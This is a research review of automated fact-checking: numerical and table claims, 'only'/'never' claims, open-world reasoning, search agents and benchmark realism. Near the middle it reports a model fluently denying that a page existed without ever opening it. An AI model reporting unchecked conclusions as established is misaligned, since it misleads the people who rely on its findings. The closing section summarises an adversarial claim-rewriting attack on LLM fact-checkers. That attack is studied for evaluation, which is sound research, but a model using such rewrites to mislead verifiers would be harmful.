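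This example also shows a risk of doing arithmetic in text. The model's published working adds up the reused water correctly but miswrites the total as 1,999,107 in the division. That division would give 101.5%, but the working gives 55.82%, the same figure as the claim. The error may be the researchers' typo. If the model made it, the model may have copied the answer from the claim, whereas a calculator would have returned 101.5% and exposed the mistake.

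A good verdict score can hide poor cell selection, as it did with LPA. In a contest on scientific tables, scores for finding the evidence were "still quite low", according to *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021). The best verdict score was 85%. Saha's team reached 90% on the same data in 2026, but that figure doesn't measure which cells the system used.

Real statistical tables can also be much larger than the ones in these tests. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) notes that TabFact, FEVEROUS and SciTab all use tables that average fewer than 100 rows. It builds claims from the much larger tables of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics.

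Training models on each step separately can make them better at choosing cells. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to match the claim's terms to the table, extract the values and then calculate. With only 350 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 63% to 86% on claims about company accounts, matching GPT-4o when it reasoned in steps.

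The same study reports that its best model scored 70% on SciTab and GPT-4o scored 55%, but the GPT-4o score looks too low. Always answering Supported would have scored 53% on those claims. When Saha's team tested GPT-4o on a version of SciTab that should be harder, because it also had to work with tables found by a search, it had a macro-F1 of 71.

### What "nearly doubled" means

Visits to the Eastham clinic rose from 35,000 to 66,000, or by a factor of 1.89. Arithmetic gives the ratio but doesn't settle whether visits "nearly doubled". Most readers would probably accept the phrase at 1.89 and reject it at 1.5, but there is no agreed cutoff in between. A program that checks the claim needs a cutoff anyway, and a model reasoning in text may use a different one each time.

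In a sample of 60 refuted SciTab claims, 33% were false because of a wrong word of approximation and 42% because of a wrong calculation.

Comparisons can be just as vague. One SciTab claim is that models using a method called BoC outperform models using two other methods. BoC beat one of them on every measure, but only tied with the other on some. A 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI rejected the claim because BoC didn't win on every measure. Two other models took "outperform" to mean better overall and accepted the claim, which matches the dataset's label.

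The OpenAI model was also strict about amounts. It refuted a claim that a company had increased a loan facility to $750 million, because the amounts borrowed and still available came to $729.2 million. Saha and colleagues consider this too precise for financial reporting, where rounding is common. They found these errors by looking at cases where adding this model as a reviewer led to a wrong verdict, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

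Being more lenient causes the opposite error, since the right tolerance depends on the wording of the claim. Let $c$ be the number in the claim, $e$ the number in the evidence and $t$ the largest relative difference that the verifier will accept:

$$\text{"about } c\text{"}: \ \frac{|e - c|}{|c|} \leq t \qquad\qquad \text{"more than } c\text{"}: \ e > c$$

If a film earned $24.9 million, the claim that it earned about $25 million is true for any reasonable tolerance $t$, because the two figures differ by only 0.4%. The claim that it earned more than $25 million is still false.

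### Numbers in real fact-checks

QuanTemp has 15,514 claims from 45 fact-checking organisations. About 47% concern statistics, 27% dates and times, 15% ranges of values and 11% comparisons. The claims are labelled True, False or Conflicting, and many of the Conflicting ones are only partly right.

One claim is that under a Republican plan, US families earning $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence contains both numbers, but the increase would apply to only 8 million of the nearly 122 million households earning up to about that amount. The claim is therefore false, although its figures match the source. Checking it takes no arithmetic, but the verifier has to identify which group the average describes.

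The best system in the 2024 study had a macro-F1 of 58.3 when it searched for evidence. Models given the fact-checkers' own explanations reached only 62.9, so most of the difficulty remained even with good evidence. The 31.6% gain from splitting claims applied only to comparisons, which were among the hardest claims. Across the whole dataset, splitting raised the score from 52.5 to 57.1. GPT-4 scored 36.5 with a few worked examples, well below small models trained on the task.

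QuanTemp became the basis for the numerical task at CheckThat! 2025, a public contest, according to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which describes one of the entries. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a new version of the task that lets models use more computation on each claim. It also evaluates the reasons they give, where earlier contests mainly measured accuracy. For work on the search step, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) added a collection of documents with the relevant evidence marked for each claim.

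### Changing only the number

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It alters the numbers in true QuanTemp claims to make the claims false, then gives models the altered claims with the original evidence. In the paper's example, the altered claim puts US unemployment in February 2020 at "six percent", while the evidence still gives the correct figure of 3.5%.

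The table shows percentage accuracy for GPT-5.4 Pro and two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained only on ordinary QuanTemp claims and the other trained on those claims plus claims with altered numbers.

| Change to the true claim | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | Qwen3-8B, altered numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (still true) | 78.1 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Wrong number, switched between digits and words | 86.1 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
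| Wrong number after "about" | 92.7 | 8.6 | 95.7 |
| Wrong range | 93.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 |
| Random number of the same length | 90.1 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Inverted value | 39.2 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
| Number replaced by # symbols | 17.0 | 5.6 | 100.0 |

Ordinary training produced a model that hardly used the numbers. It correctly classified 96% of the unaltered true claims and 97% of the false ones, but still accepted more than 90% of the true claims after their numbers were changed. It had probably learned to classify claims by other features of the text, which is enough when the numbers haven't been altered.

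GPT-5.4 Pro was much better at noticing wrong numbers. It averaged only 74.0% across all the altered claims, but the last row, a questionable test, lowers this figure a lot. A claim that unemployment fell to "####" contains no number to check, so NEI would be a more natural label than False, but the models could only answer true or false. Without these claims, the average would be about 87%. The poor result on inverted values comes from only 52 claims.

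GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims but accepted fewer than 5% of the unaltered false ones. Its tendency to answer False probably helped it on the altered claims. Its main problem with real numerical claims may be rejecting true ones. However, some of the evidence may have been incomplete, because Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' summaries of their verdicts.

Training on altered numbers taught the model too simple a rule, although it seemed to solve the problem. The next test used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. In the pairs chosen for the test, a changed number in the sentence determines whether the claim is true. The trained model judged both versions correctly for only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for Qwen3-8B without any extra training. It accepted "$24.9 million" as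 support for "more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. Warning the model about this error in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

Adding VitaminC examples to the training data raised the figure to 97% and slightly improved the model's performance on the altered QuanTemp claims. The model could therefore learn both skills, but it needed examples of each.

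## Can a verifier establish "only", "largest" or "never"?

A table of visits to three clinics shows which of them had the most, because it includes all three. Most sources don't guarantee that they include every candidate. Hidey and colleagues take "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa" from the media researcher Lucas Graves as an example of a claim that automated systems struggle with. A verifier can refute it by finding one smaller country, such as the Gambia. To confirm the true claim "Seychelles is the smallest country in Africa", the verifier needs the areas of all 54 African countries, or a source that ranks them.

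### A statement about everything else

The same asymmetry applies to claims with "only", "all" and "never". In the table, $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is". $C(x)$ means $x$ is an African country, $A(x)$ is the area of $x$, and $K(x)$ means $x$ has a coastline. $P(x)$ means Phillip D'Antoni produced the film $x$, and $W(t)$ means the tennis player Simona Halep won Wimbledon in year $t$. $s$ is Seychelles and $b$ is *Bullitt*.

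| Claim | Logical form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Seychelles is the smallest country in Africa | $C(s) \wedge \forall x\,[(C(x) \wedge x \neq s) \to A(s) < A(x)]$ | One African country that is no larger |
| D'Antoni produced only *Bullitt* | $P(b) \wedge \forall x\,[P(x) \to x = b]$ | One other film he produced |
| All African countries have a coastline | $\forall x\,[C(x) \to K(x)]$ | One landlocked African country |
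| Halep has never won Wimbledon | $\neg\exists t\,W(t)$, or equally $\forall t\,\neg W(t)$ | One year in which she won |

Every claim in the table covers countries, films or years that it doesn't name. The first two also contain a positive statement that matches the evidence. The page on *Bullitt* confirms that D'Antoni produced it, so a verifier that stops there may accept the second claim. The claim is false because he also produced *The French Connection*. When an attacker makes a true sentence false by adding "only", the refuting evidence is on a page that the claim doesn't mention.

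Confirming the Seychelles claim takes 53 comparisons. If a verifier gets each one right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 53 right only 59% of the time. Few of these comparisons are close, though, so a country missing from the list is probably a bigger risk than a wrong comparison.

The verifier also has to know which items belong in the category. The sentence "The Gambia is the smallest country in mainland Africa" is true, and it contains every word of the false claim "The Gambia is the smallest country in Africa". Some categories have no agreed boundary. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that a country's number of islands depends on whether islets and rocks count.

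### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, anything a source doesn't record is false. This is reasonable for a company's list of its own employees. Under the open-world assumption, anything a source doesn't record is unknown, which suits Wikipedia and most large databases.

Razniewski's team illustrate the difference with a small database entry on Marie Curie. It lists one citizenship, Polish, and two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. It lacks her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A verifier with only this entry would label claims as follows:

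| Claim | Closed world | Open world | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was a Polish citizen | Supported | Supported | True |
| Curie was never an Australian citizen | Supported | NEI | True |
| Curie was only ever a Polish citizen | Supported | NEI | False |
| Curie never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Supported | NEI | False |

Under the closed-world assumption, two gaps in the database lead to false verdicts. The open-world assumption avoids this, but a verifier that relies on it can never confirm a negative claim from a missing record, however obvious the claim is. FEVER's annotators made the open-world assumption when they labelled "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo (NEI).

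A verifier can also treat some parts of a source as complete and the rest as possibly incomplete. The source may declare a list complete, as the film database IMDb does for some casts. A count can also show that a list is complete. If a reliable text puts the number of physics laureates at 218 and a list has 218 correct names, nobody is missing. Some attributes can have only one value, so if a source gives someone's birthplace as Warsaw, it can't be Paris. A cruder rule assumes that if a source gives any value for an attribute, it gives them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds, but in their example a verifier using the rule would wrongly conclude that Poland was Curie's only country of citizenship.

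### When silence is evidence

A source's silence counts as evidence to the extent that the source would have mentioned the fact. Let $H$ mean that an event happened and $S$ that a search found no mention of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S \mid H)\,P(H) + P(S \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose that, before any search, the probability that the event happened is 20%, and that no source reports events that didn't happen, so $P(S \mid \neg H) = 1$. If the source records a real event with probability $m$, and the search finds that record with probability $r$, then $P(S \mid H) = 1 - mr$.

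| Source and search | $m$ | $r$ | Chance the event happened, after no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official record, read in full | 95% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Official record, searched badly | 95% | 50% | 11.6% |
| News site that rarely covers the subject | 10% | 100% | 18.4% |

If the verifier reads the entire official record and finds no mention of the event, "this never happened" is almost certain. The lack of a mention on the news site barely changes the starting estimate. Several sources that don't mention the event are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If three independent sources would each mention the event half the time and none does, the chance that it happened falls to 3%. If all three copy the same news agency, the chance is 11%, the same as with one source.

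Professional fact-checkers sometimes refute a claim mainly because no trusted evidence supports it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 claims and found that this was the main reason in five cases. One claim in the study was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that the vaccine would not kill sharks, although credible outlets would probably have reported such a plan. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil from sharks. By contrast, one interview transcript is enough to refute "Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus".

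Readers also draw conclusions from what a sentence leaves out. "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that she had no other daughters, although it doesn't say so. Classifiers that try to detect whether a text mentions every item reached F1 scores of only 45% to 75% across five kinds of fact, according to Razniewski's survey. A verifier shouldn't base a verdict on such a hint alone.

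### How "only" gives away the label

In FEVER, the word "only" predicts a claim's label about as well as "not" does. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, found "only" in about 4% of the training claims. In samples with equal numbers of each label, guessing the most common label for claims containing "only" would be right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for "not".

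In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 86% of training claims containing "only ever" were labelled Refuted, as were 90% of those with "yet to" and 88% of those with "failed to". They attribute such patterns to the way annotators altered true claims to make false ones. Another probable cause is that a single Wikipedia sentence can easily refute an "only" claim but can seldom confirm one.

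To remove these hints, Schuster's team took 239 claims with their evidence and wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each. One original claim is "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life". The original evidence refutes it by placing him in a Los Angeles street gang. The new evidence supports it, because it has him born in Havana and never leaving Cuba. Each claim appears once as Supported and once as Refuted, so a verifier can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone.

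A BERT model trained on FEVER was right about 86% of ordinary Supported and Refuted claims but only 58% of the newly written pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Giving more weight to training examples in which a phrase usually found with one label appeared with another raised this to 62%. A verifier with this bias would tend to reject true claims containing "only" and might miss false ones containing a rarer word such as "sole". There is no reason to expect the same bias in language models that never trained on FEVER, but a developer who tests them on FEVER can't tell from the score whether they checked the "only".

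### Whether models can tell a complete list from a partial one

A verifier that finds no match in a list has to judge whether the list covers the whole question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgement in isolation. One question is whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same titles each time, and none contains the phrase. The correct answer is "no" if the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search or the full index of the main track alone.

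In general, answering "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for its own scope $S(E)$ and that scope contains the question's scope, $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$. The team generated 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair have the same question and listed facts and differ only in coverage. The table shows percentages for three small models, first with a plain prompt and then with an explanation of the rule and an instruction to reason in steps.

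| Model and prompt | Wrong "no" on inadequate evidence | Wrong "unknown" on complete evidence | Both examples in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

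If a claim says that something never happened, a wrong "no" marks it Supported without proof, while a wrong "unknown" marks it NEI even though the evidence establishes it without any sentence stating it. Prompts that reduced one error often increased the other. When Qwen had the rule, asking it to check its answer cut wrong "no" answers from 27% to 9% but raised wrong "unknown" answers from 13% to 42%.

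The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got 95% to 100% of pairs right when the text described its coverage, but only 6% to 15% when the type of source was the only clue. They nearly always recognised the complete source but usually treated the partial one as complete too. The program that generated the examples also labelled them, and the study gives no human score, so some of these cases may be ambiguous to people as well.

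The pattern was similar with real conference proceedings. When given the rule and told to reason, all three models identified the full index of one collection as insufficient to answer a question about two at least 93% of the time. When the list was a partial selection of titles from both collections, Qwen identified the list as insufficient 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

### Whether search agents can find every member

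On the open web, a verifier often has to compile the list itself and decide when to stop looking. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested agents on 900 questions, many of which require a complete list, such as every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent gave exactly the right answer to 66% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to 65%. The Gemini agent's average F1 score was higher, at 82, because many of its wrong lists were nearly right. Some lacked a few obscure items and others included items that didn't belong. One missing item may not matter in a summary, but it could be the one that refutes an "only" claim. An attacker can choose a claim whose only counterexample is obscure.

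Running the Gemini agent eight times per question raised the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 86%. The higher figure may count a question as correct if any of the eight runs succeeded, in which case a verifier would still have to work out which list was complete. These agents date from late 2025, so current ones probably do better.

To verify a superlative, a checker also needs a value for every item on the list. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) tests Korean-language web agents on sets that have an official complete list. As the tasks got harder, the agents remained fairly good at finding the members but became much worse at filling in whole rows and tables. An agent could therefore list every African country but lack the areas it needs to identify the largest.

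A verifier can estimate how much a list is missing by searching twice. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark the first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the first search finds $M$ items and a share $r$ of the items in the second search were also in the first, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{M}{r}$$

Suppose the first search finds 40 items and the second finds 30, 24 of which the first also found. Then $r$ is 0.8 and the estimated total is 50. Together the searches found 46 different items, so about four are still missing. The estimate is too low if both searches favour well-known items, as web searches tend to do. Razniewski and colleagues report that related methods that use the editing history of Wikidata, a public database, converged on the true number for five of the eight categories tested.

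### When a search finds nothing

Even a very large collection of text can't prove that something doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and treats a concept as non-existent if it doesn't appear in a large web corpus. A web search then flagged 4.6% of these concepts as existing. A search for "constantflow element" may also miss "constant flow element" because the spelling differs.

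A failed search can also push an agent towards a wrong answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the documents supporting the correct answer from the search results, and every model tested did worse than it had with no search. The agents abandoned correct answers they could have given from memory, when they should have given the unhelpful results little weight.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks whether an agent looked in the right places before denying that something exists. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a page existed in a simulated company's files. It answered no, with a fluent explanation, but the page did exist and the model had never opened it. Two other language models read the answer without seeing the search record and scored it 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. A second model that reviews only the written answer therefore offers little protection against this error.

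Across 39 such questions, DeepSeek's average answer score was 0.36 when it could search and 0.49 when it couldn't. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but searching didn't make its answers about absence reliable.

### What a verifier can responsibly report

The verifier should record how each search ended. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, distinguishes between searches that work but find nothing, searches that fail, and searches that return outdated information. For example, a database timeout doesn't show that a facility has no free capacity. An empty result justifies a negative conclusion only if the source has sufficient coverage.

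A negative conclusion should also cover only what was searched. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies this rule to agents in a simulated world. An agent may conclude that an object isn't in a container only after opening the container and receiving a full list of its contents, and it may conclude nothing about other places. In the conference example, a verifier with an official index of the main track can report that "no main-track paper had this title" is supported and that the claim about the whole conference is NEI.

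One new event can make a negative claim false. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when she won. The verifier should therefore give the date of its source and, if possible, judge the claim as of the date it was made.

When a verifier refutes a claim, the counterexample is the most useful thing to report. "Refuted: D'Antoni also produced *The French Connection*" lets a reader check the verdict in seconds. When it supports a claim, it can report the closest rival it found. For the claim that Seychelles is the smallest African country, a full report might read "Supported for land area among the 54 African members of the United Nations, according to a table from 2025; the next smallest, São Tomé and Príncipe, is about twice as large". A reader can see from the gap that small errors in the table wouldn't change the verdict, and from the stated scope which territories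 the verifier didn't consider.

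## Do the test claims resemble real misinformation?

Most error rates for long chains of facts come from claims that paid annotators wrote from Wikipedia. These rates apply to real misinformation only if real claims are hard for similar reasons.

HoVer's 4-hop Ford Fusion claim can be compared with a Facebook post from January 2021. The post claimed that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden ordered that all federal vehicles be electric. PolitiFact rated the post Mostly False (Kertscher, 2021, *Facebook post misrepresents Pelosi stock trade, Biden policy on electric vehicles*).

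| | HoVer claim | Claim in the Facebook post |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 23 words, as PolitiFact summarised it |
| Names | Describes the car and its driver without naming them | Names Pelosi, Biden and Tesla |
| Main difficulty | Working out which car and driver it means | Checking who bought what, when, and what Biden signed |
| Evidence | Four Wikipedia articles | Twelve listed sources, including a House filing, an executive order, news reports and an email from a spokesman |

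The HoVer claim is hard to search for, but once a verifier has the names, it can find each fact stated plainly on Wikipedia. A single search should find relevant pages for the Pelosi claim, but the verifier then has to get several details right. Pelosi's husband made the purchase, and he bought options, which are rights to buy stock at a set price. He bought them on 22 December, more than a month before Biden announced his plan for the federal fleet. The order that Biden signed on 25 January didn't mention electric vehicles. A second order two days later told agencies to move towards clean vehicles but didn't require the whole fleet to be electric. A verifier could also mistake the date of Pelosi's disclosure, 21 January, for the date of the purchase, which would make the post look nearly right.

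The post also implies that Pelosi used inside information. Kertscher pointed out that Biden had promised during his campaign to buy clean vehicles, so the policy was no secret.

### How much checking real claims need

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, measured the complexity of PolitiFact claims by the number of questions a checker has to answer. Their dataset, ClaimDecomp, contains 1,200 claims. Annotators read each claim and PolitiFact's paragraph justifying its rating, then wrote the yes-or-no questions that the paragraph addressed, an average of 2.7 per claim. For the Pelosi claim, one annotator asked whether she bought the stock the day before the order, whether the order covered all federal vehicles, and whether the purchase was improper insider trading.

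The third question is what Chen and colleagues call an implied question, because asking it requires knowledge from outside the claim. They found about one per claim in a sample of 100 claims. Most required specialist knowledge or background to the claim. Others required care with statistics, such as noticing that the country with the most gun deaths may not have the highest rate. A language model trained on the dataset produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given PolitiFact's justification, those figures rose to 95% and 50%. HoVer doesn't test this skill, because its claims state everything a verifier has to check, even if they leave out the names.

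ClaimDecomp claims average about 33 words and punctuation marks, close to the 31.6 average for HoVer's 4-hop claims, but the ClaimDecomp team had removed every claim with three or fewer verbs. They also collected claims separately for each PolitiFact rating, so the dataset can't show how common each rating is.

The team also tried to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received, using the share of its questions answered "yes". The prediction was right for only 29% of 50 claims, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common rating. Removing irrelevant questions raised accuracy to 45%. Some errors arose because the method counted all questions equally, though some mattered more than others.

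AVeriTeC gives a similar figure of 2.6 questions per claim, from a broader sample. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 fact-checking articles from 2020 and 2021. They kept every claim fact-checkers had marked true, because such claims are scarce, and a random selection of the rest. One annotator extracted the claim and added missing context, such as the country and date for "unemployment is rising". A second wrote questions and answered them from web pages, and a third gave a verdict from those answers alone. The added context makes AVeriTeC's claims easier to check than the original posts and speeches.

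The evidence came from 2,989 websites, and Wikipedia supplied only 1.4% of it. The annotators could not find answers to between 3% and 5% of the questions. About 30% of the original fact-checks relied on experts, whose answers may not have been online before the journalist asked.

Many real compound claims are also lists of facts rather than chains. One example in AVeriTeC's guidelines is the claim that Biden's lead had disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania by 11 November 2020. Checking it takes one question per state, and the answers don't depend on each other. News organisations still projected a Biden win in three of the four states, so the claim is Refuted.

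*Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora et al., 2020) measured how many sentences a verdict depends on. For its dataset, PolitiHop, annotators read the PolitiFact articles on 500 claims and selected sets of sentences sufficient for a verdict. The sets averaged between 2.6 and 2.9 sentences. Only 24.8% of the claims needed just one sentence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. Real political claims therefore seem to require combining evidence much more often than FEVER claims do. The sentences aren't hops, though, because they all come from one article in which a journalist had already collected the facts. The paper also doesn't explain how the team chose the 500 claims.

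PolitiHop also gives some evidence on whether skill with artificial claims carries over to real ones. Transformer-XH, a model designed to combine information from several sentences, had clearly beaten BERT on FEVER and HotpotQA, but neither model was clearly better on PolitiHop. Training Transformer-XH on FEVER first didn't consistently help, whereas training it on other PolitiFact claims helped. The test set has only 200 claims, so small differences could be due to chance.

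### How often real claims are partly true

The share of fact-checks that find a claim partly true depends on the labels and on how researchers chose the claims. In PolitiHop, 15% of the claims are half-true. In AVeriTeC, 6% to 8% of the claims are labeled as having conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. However, the team tried to include every true claim, which makes all the other labels less common than in the original fact-checks.

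*Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) examined Google Fact Check, a search tool for published fact-checks, and found that 91.54% of the relevant results were rated False or Partly False. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 PolitiFact ratings from 2007 to 2021 and found that by 2021 fewer than 10% were True or Mostly True. Neither figure counts missing context separately. Both also depend on which claims journalists choose to check, and PolitiFact increasingly chose false ones after 2016, so the proportions among all misleading posts could be quite different.

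### False claims with no counter-evidence

A verifier usually refutes a claim by finding a source that contradicts it. Glockner and colleagues argue that for most real misinformation no such source exists until a fact-checker writes one. They sampled 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, and excluded 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites. They then read the fact-checkers' articles on the other 75 to see how they had refuted each claim.

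| Main way of refuting the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Showing that the claim's basis does not support it | 46.7% |
| Finding evidence that directly contradicts the claim | 26.7% |
| Tracing the claim to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 18.7% |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 6.7% |
| Relying entirely on experts | 1.3% |

One compound claim was that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable official statistics existed, so the fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. Another claim described a Dutch protest against gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. A report on the gas protest refutes this only if the reader knows that both accounts describe the same event.

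Human fact-checkers can make this connection because they trace a claim to its origin, sometimes by asking the person who made it. A verifier that searches only with the claim's wording has no basis for linking the two protests, because the claim and the report describe different things. To identify the report as evidence, it would already need the information that the claim misdescribes the gas protest.

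The sample is small, so the 26.7% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some claims also fit more than one category, although two of the researchers put nine out of ten in the same category in a trial. The argument is strongest against systems that search only by content. Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly address it by recording who made each AVeriTeC claim, so that a verifier can search for what the speaker relied on. A current agent that can open the original post and follow its links might also find the basis of the claim.

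False compound claims may be easier to refute than single ones if they contain several errors. Suppose direct counter-evidence exists for each false part with probability $g$, independently of the others. For a claim with $k$ false parts, the chance that at least one can be contradicted is

$$1 - (1-g)^k$$

If $g$ is 0.267, the chance is 27% with one false part and 71% with four. The Pelosi claim fits this pattern, since the House filing contradicts its date, its buyer and the type of purchase. But someone trying to fool a verifier needs only one false part, and can choose one that no source contradicts.

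A verifier with a perfect search score on tests such as FEVER and HoVer would still leave many real claims unresolved. The false claims in these tests are usually altered versions of true ones, so the page behind the true version is available as evidence. When no source contradicts a claim, the correct FEVER label is "not enough info" (NEI), but fact-checkers may still rate the claim false. PolitiFact, for example, puts the burden of proof on the speaker, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*.

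Tests built from real claims can have the opposite problem, because the evidence may include the published fact-check. Glockner and colleagues detected such leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a dataset with evidence from Google searches. They trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's rating from the search results alone. It was right 59% of the time when the results contained a detected leak and 23% when they didn't. AVeriTeC's annotators could use only pages published before the claim, but about 6% of the answers in its development set came from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the claim.

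### What artificial claims are good for

Artificial claims let researchers change one source of difficulty at a time. HoVer has two-, three- and four-hop versions of the Ford Fusion claim, which differ mainly in how many names they hide. Real claims with more parts also tend to differ in subject, wording and available sources, so a higher error rate could have many causes. People who write artificial claims also start from known evidence, which usually makes the labels easier to establish, despite the disputes over Refuted and NEI.

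Jiang and colleagues compare HoVer's more complicated claims to the logic puzzles in aptitude tests, which are also artificial but still measure reasoning. The comparison is fair if HoVer tests one skill. But to use HoVer to predict how a verifier will do on real claims, researchers would need to show that scores on the two kinds of claim are correlated.

Test claims don't always resemble real misinformation. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Tian and others in which web search improved an agent's verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. A developer who tested only on FEVER would have concluded that search didn't help. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports on a contest with 1,297 real claims that combine images and text, and likewise warns that results on artificial claims may not carry over to real ones.

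Known evidence also makes errors easier to trace. For the Wikipedia claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could check whether the judge received the exact sentences that annotators had marked. When they searched the full web collections for AVeriTeC, they could check only whether the judge received the cited pages. A missing page didn't prove that the judge lacked the facts, because another page might contain them.

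The AVeriTeC contests have had the same difficulty with scoring, because a verdict counts only if the system's evidence matches the annotators' closely enough. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers originally measured the match by comparing words, but had a language model judge it in 2025. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, reports that the winner scored 0.33 on the new measure and 0.41 on the old one. Another system had the highest old score, 0.49, but only 0.20 on the new measure. The ranking on real claims therefore depended heavily on how the organisers matched evidence. FEVER and HoVer avoid this by listing the exact sentences that count as evidence, though they can penalise a system for using a good source that isn't on the list.

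### Whether models already know the answers

A language model may have seen the FEVER and HoVer datasets during training, including their labels, as well as the Wikipedia pages behind the claims. Facts it remembers can help it check real claims about the same subjects, but the labels are useful only on the test.

AVeriTeC puts its latest claims in the test set, which ends in December 2021, to limit leaks from training data. The paper notes that this rules out leaks only for models whose training data stops before the test period begins in late 2020. Newer models may have been trained on the fact-checks for every test claim. Pavlíček and colleagues chose a version of their search system's vector model whose fine-tuning data excluded FEVER, but this doesn't affect what the judging model has memorized.

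Scores without evidence give only a rough idea of how many labels a model has memorised. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was right on 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims without evidence, while InFact, a system that uses GPT-4o with evidence, was right on 72.4%. Since 61% of those claims are Refuted, always answering Refuted would have beaten GPT-4o alone. The low score suggests that GPT-4o had not memorised most of the labels, but it could have memorised some.

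Contamination would normally raise scores, so researchers are more likely to have undercounted failures than overcounted them. It could still distort comparisons between claims. HoVer's 2-hop claims, for example, are rewritten HotpotQA questions that had been public since 2018. If models remember those questions and answers, they may do better on 2-hop claims than on the longer versions, which would make the decline with each hop look steeper than it should.

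### Real claims rewritten to mislead

*DECEIVE-AFC* attacks fact-checkers with rewritten versions of real claims. It used a language-model system to rewrite 1,642 claims from the MOCHEG dataset while trying to keep their meaning, then tested three fact-checkers that search the web: HiSS, DEFAME and LEMMA. An attack succeeded if the verdict became wrong and the rewritten claim passed checks that its meaning was still the same.

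| System | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, rewritten claims | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

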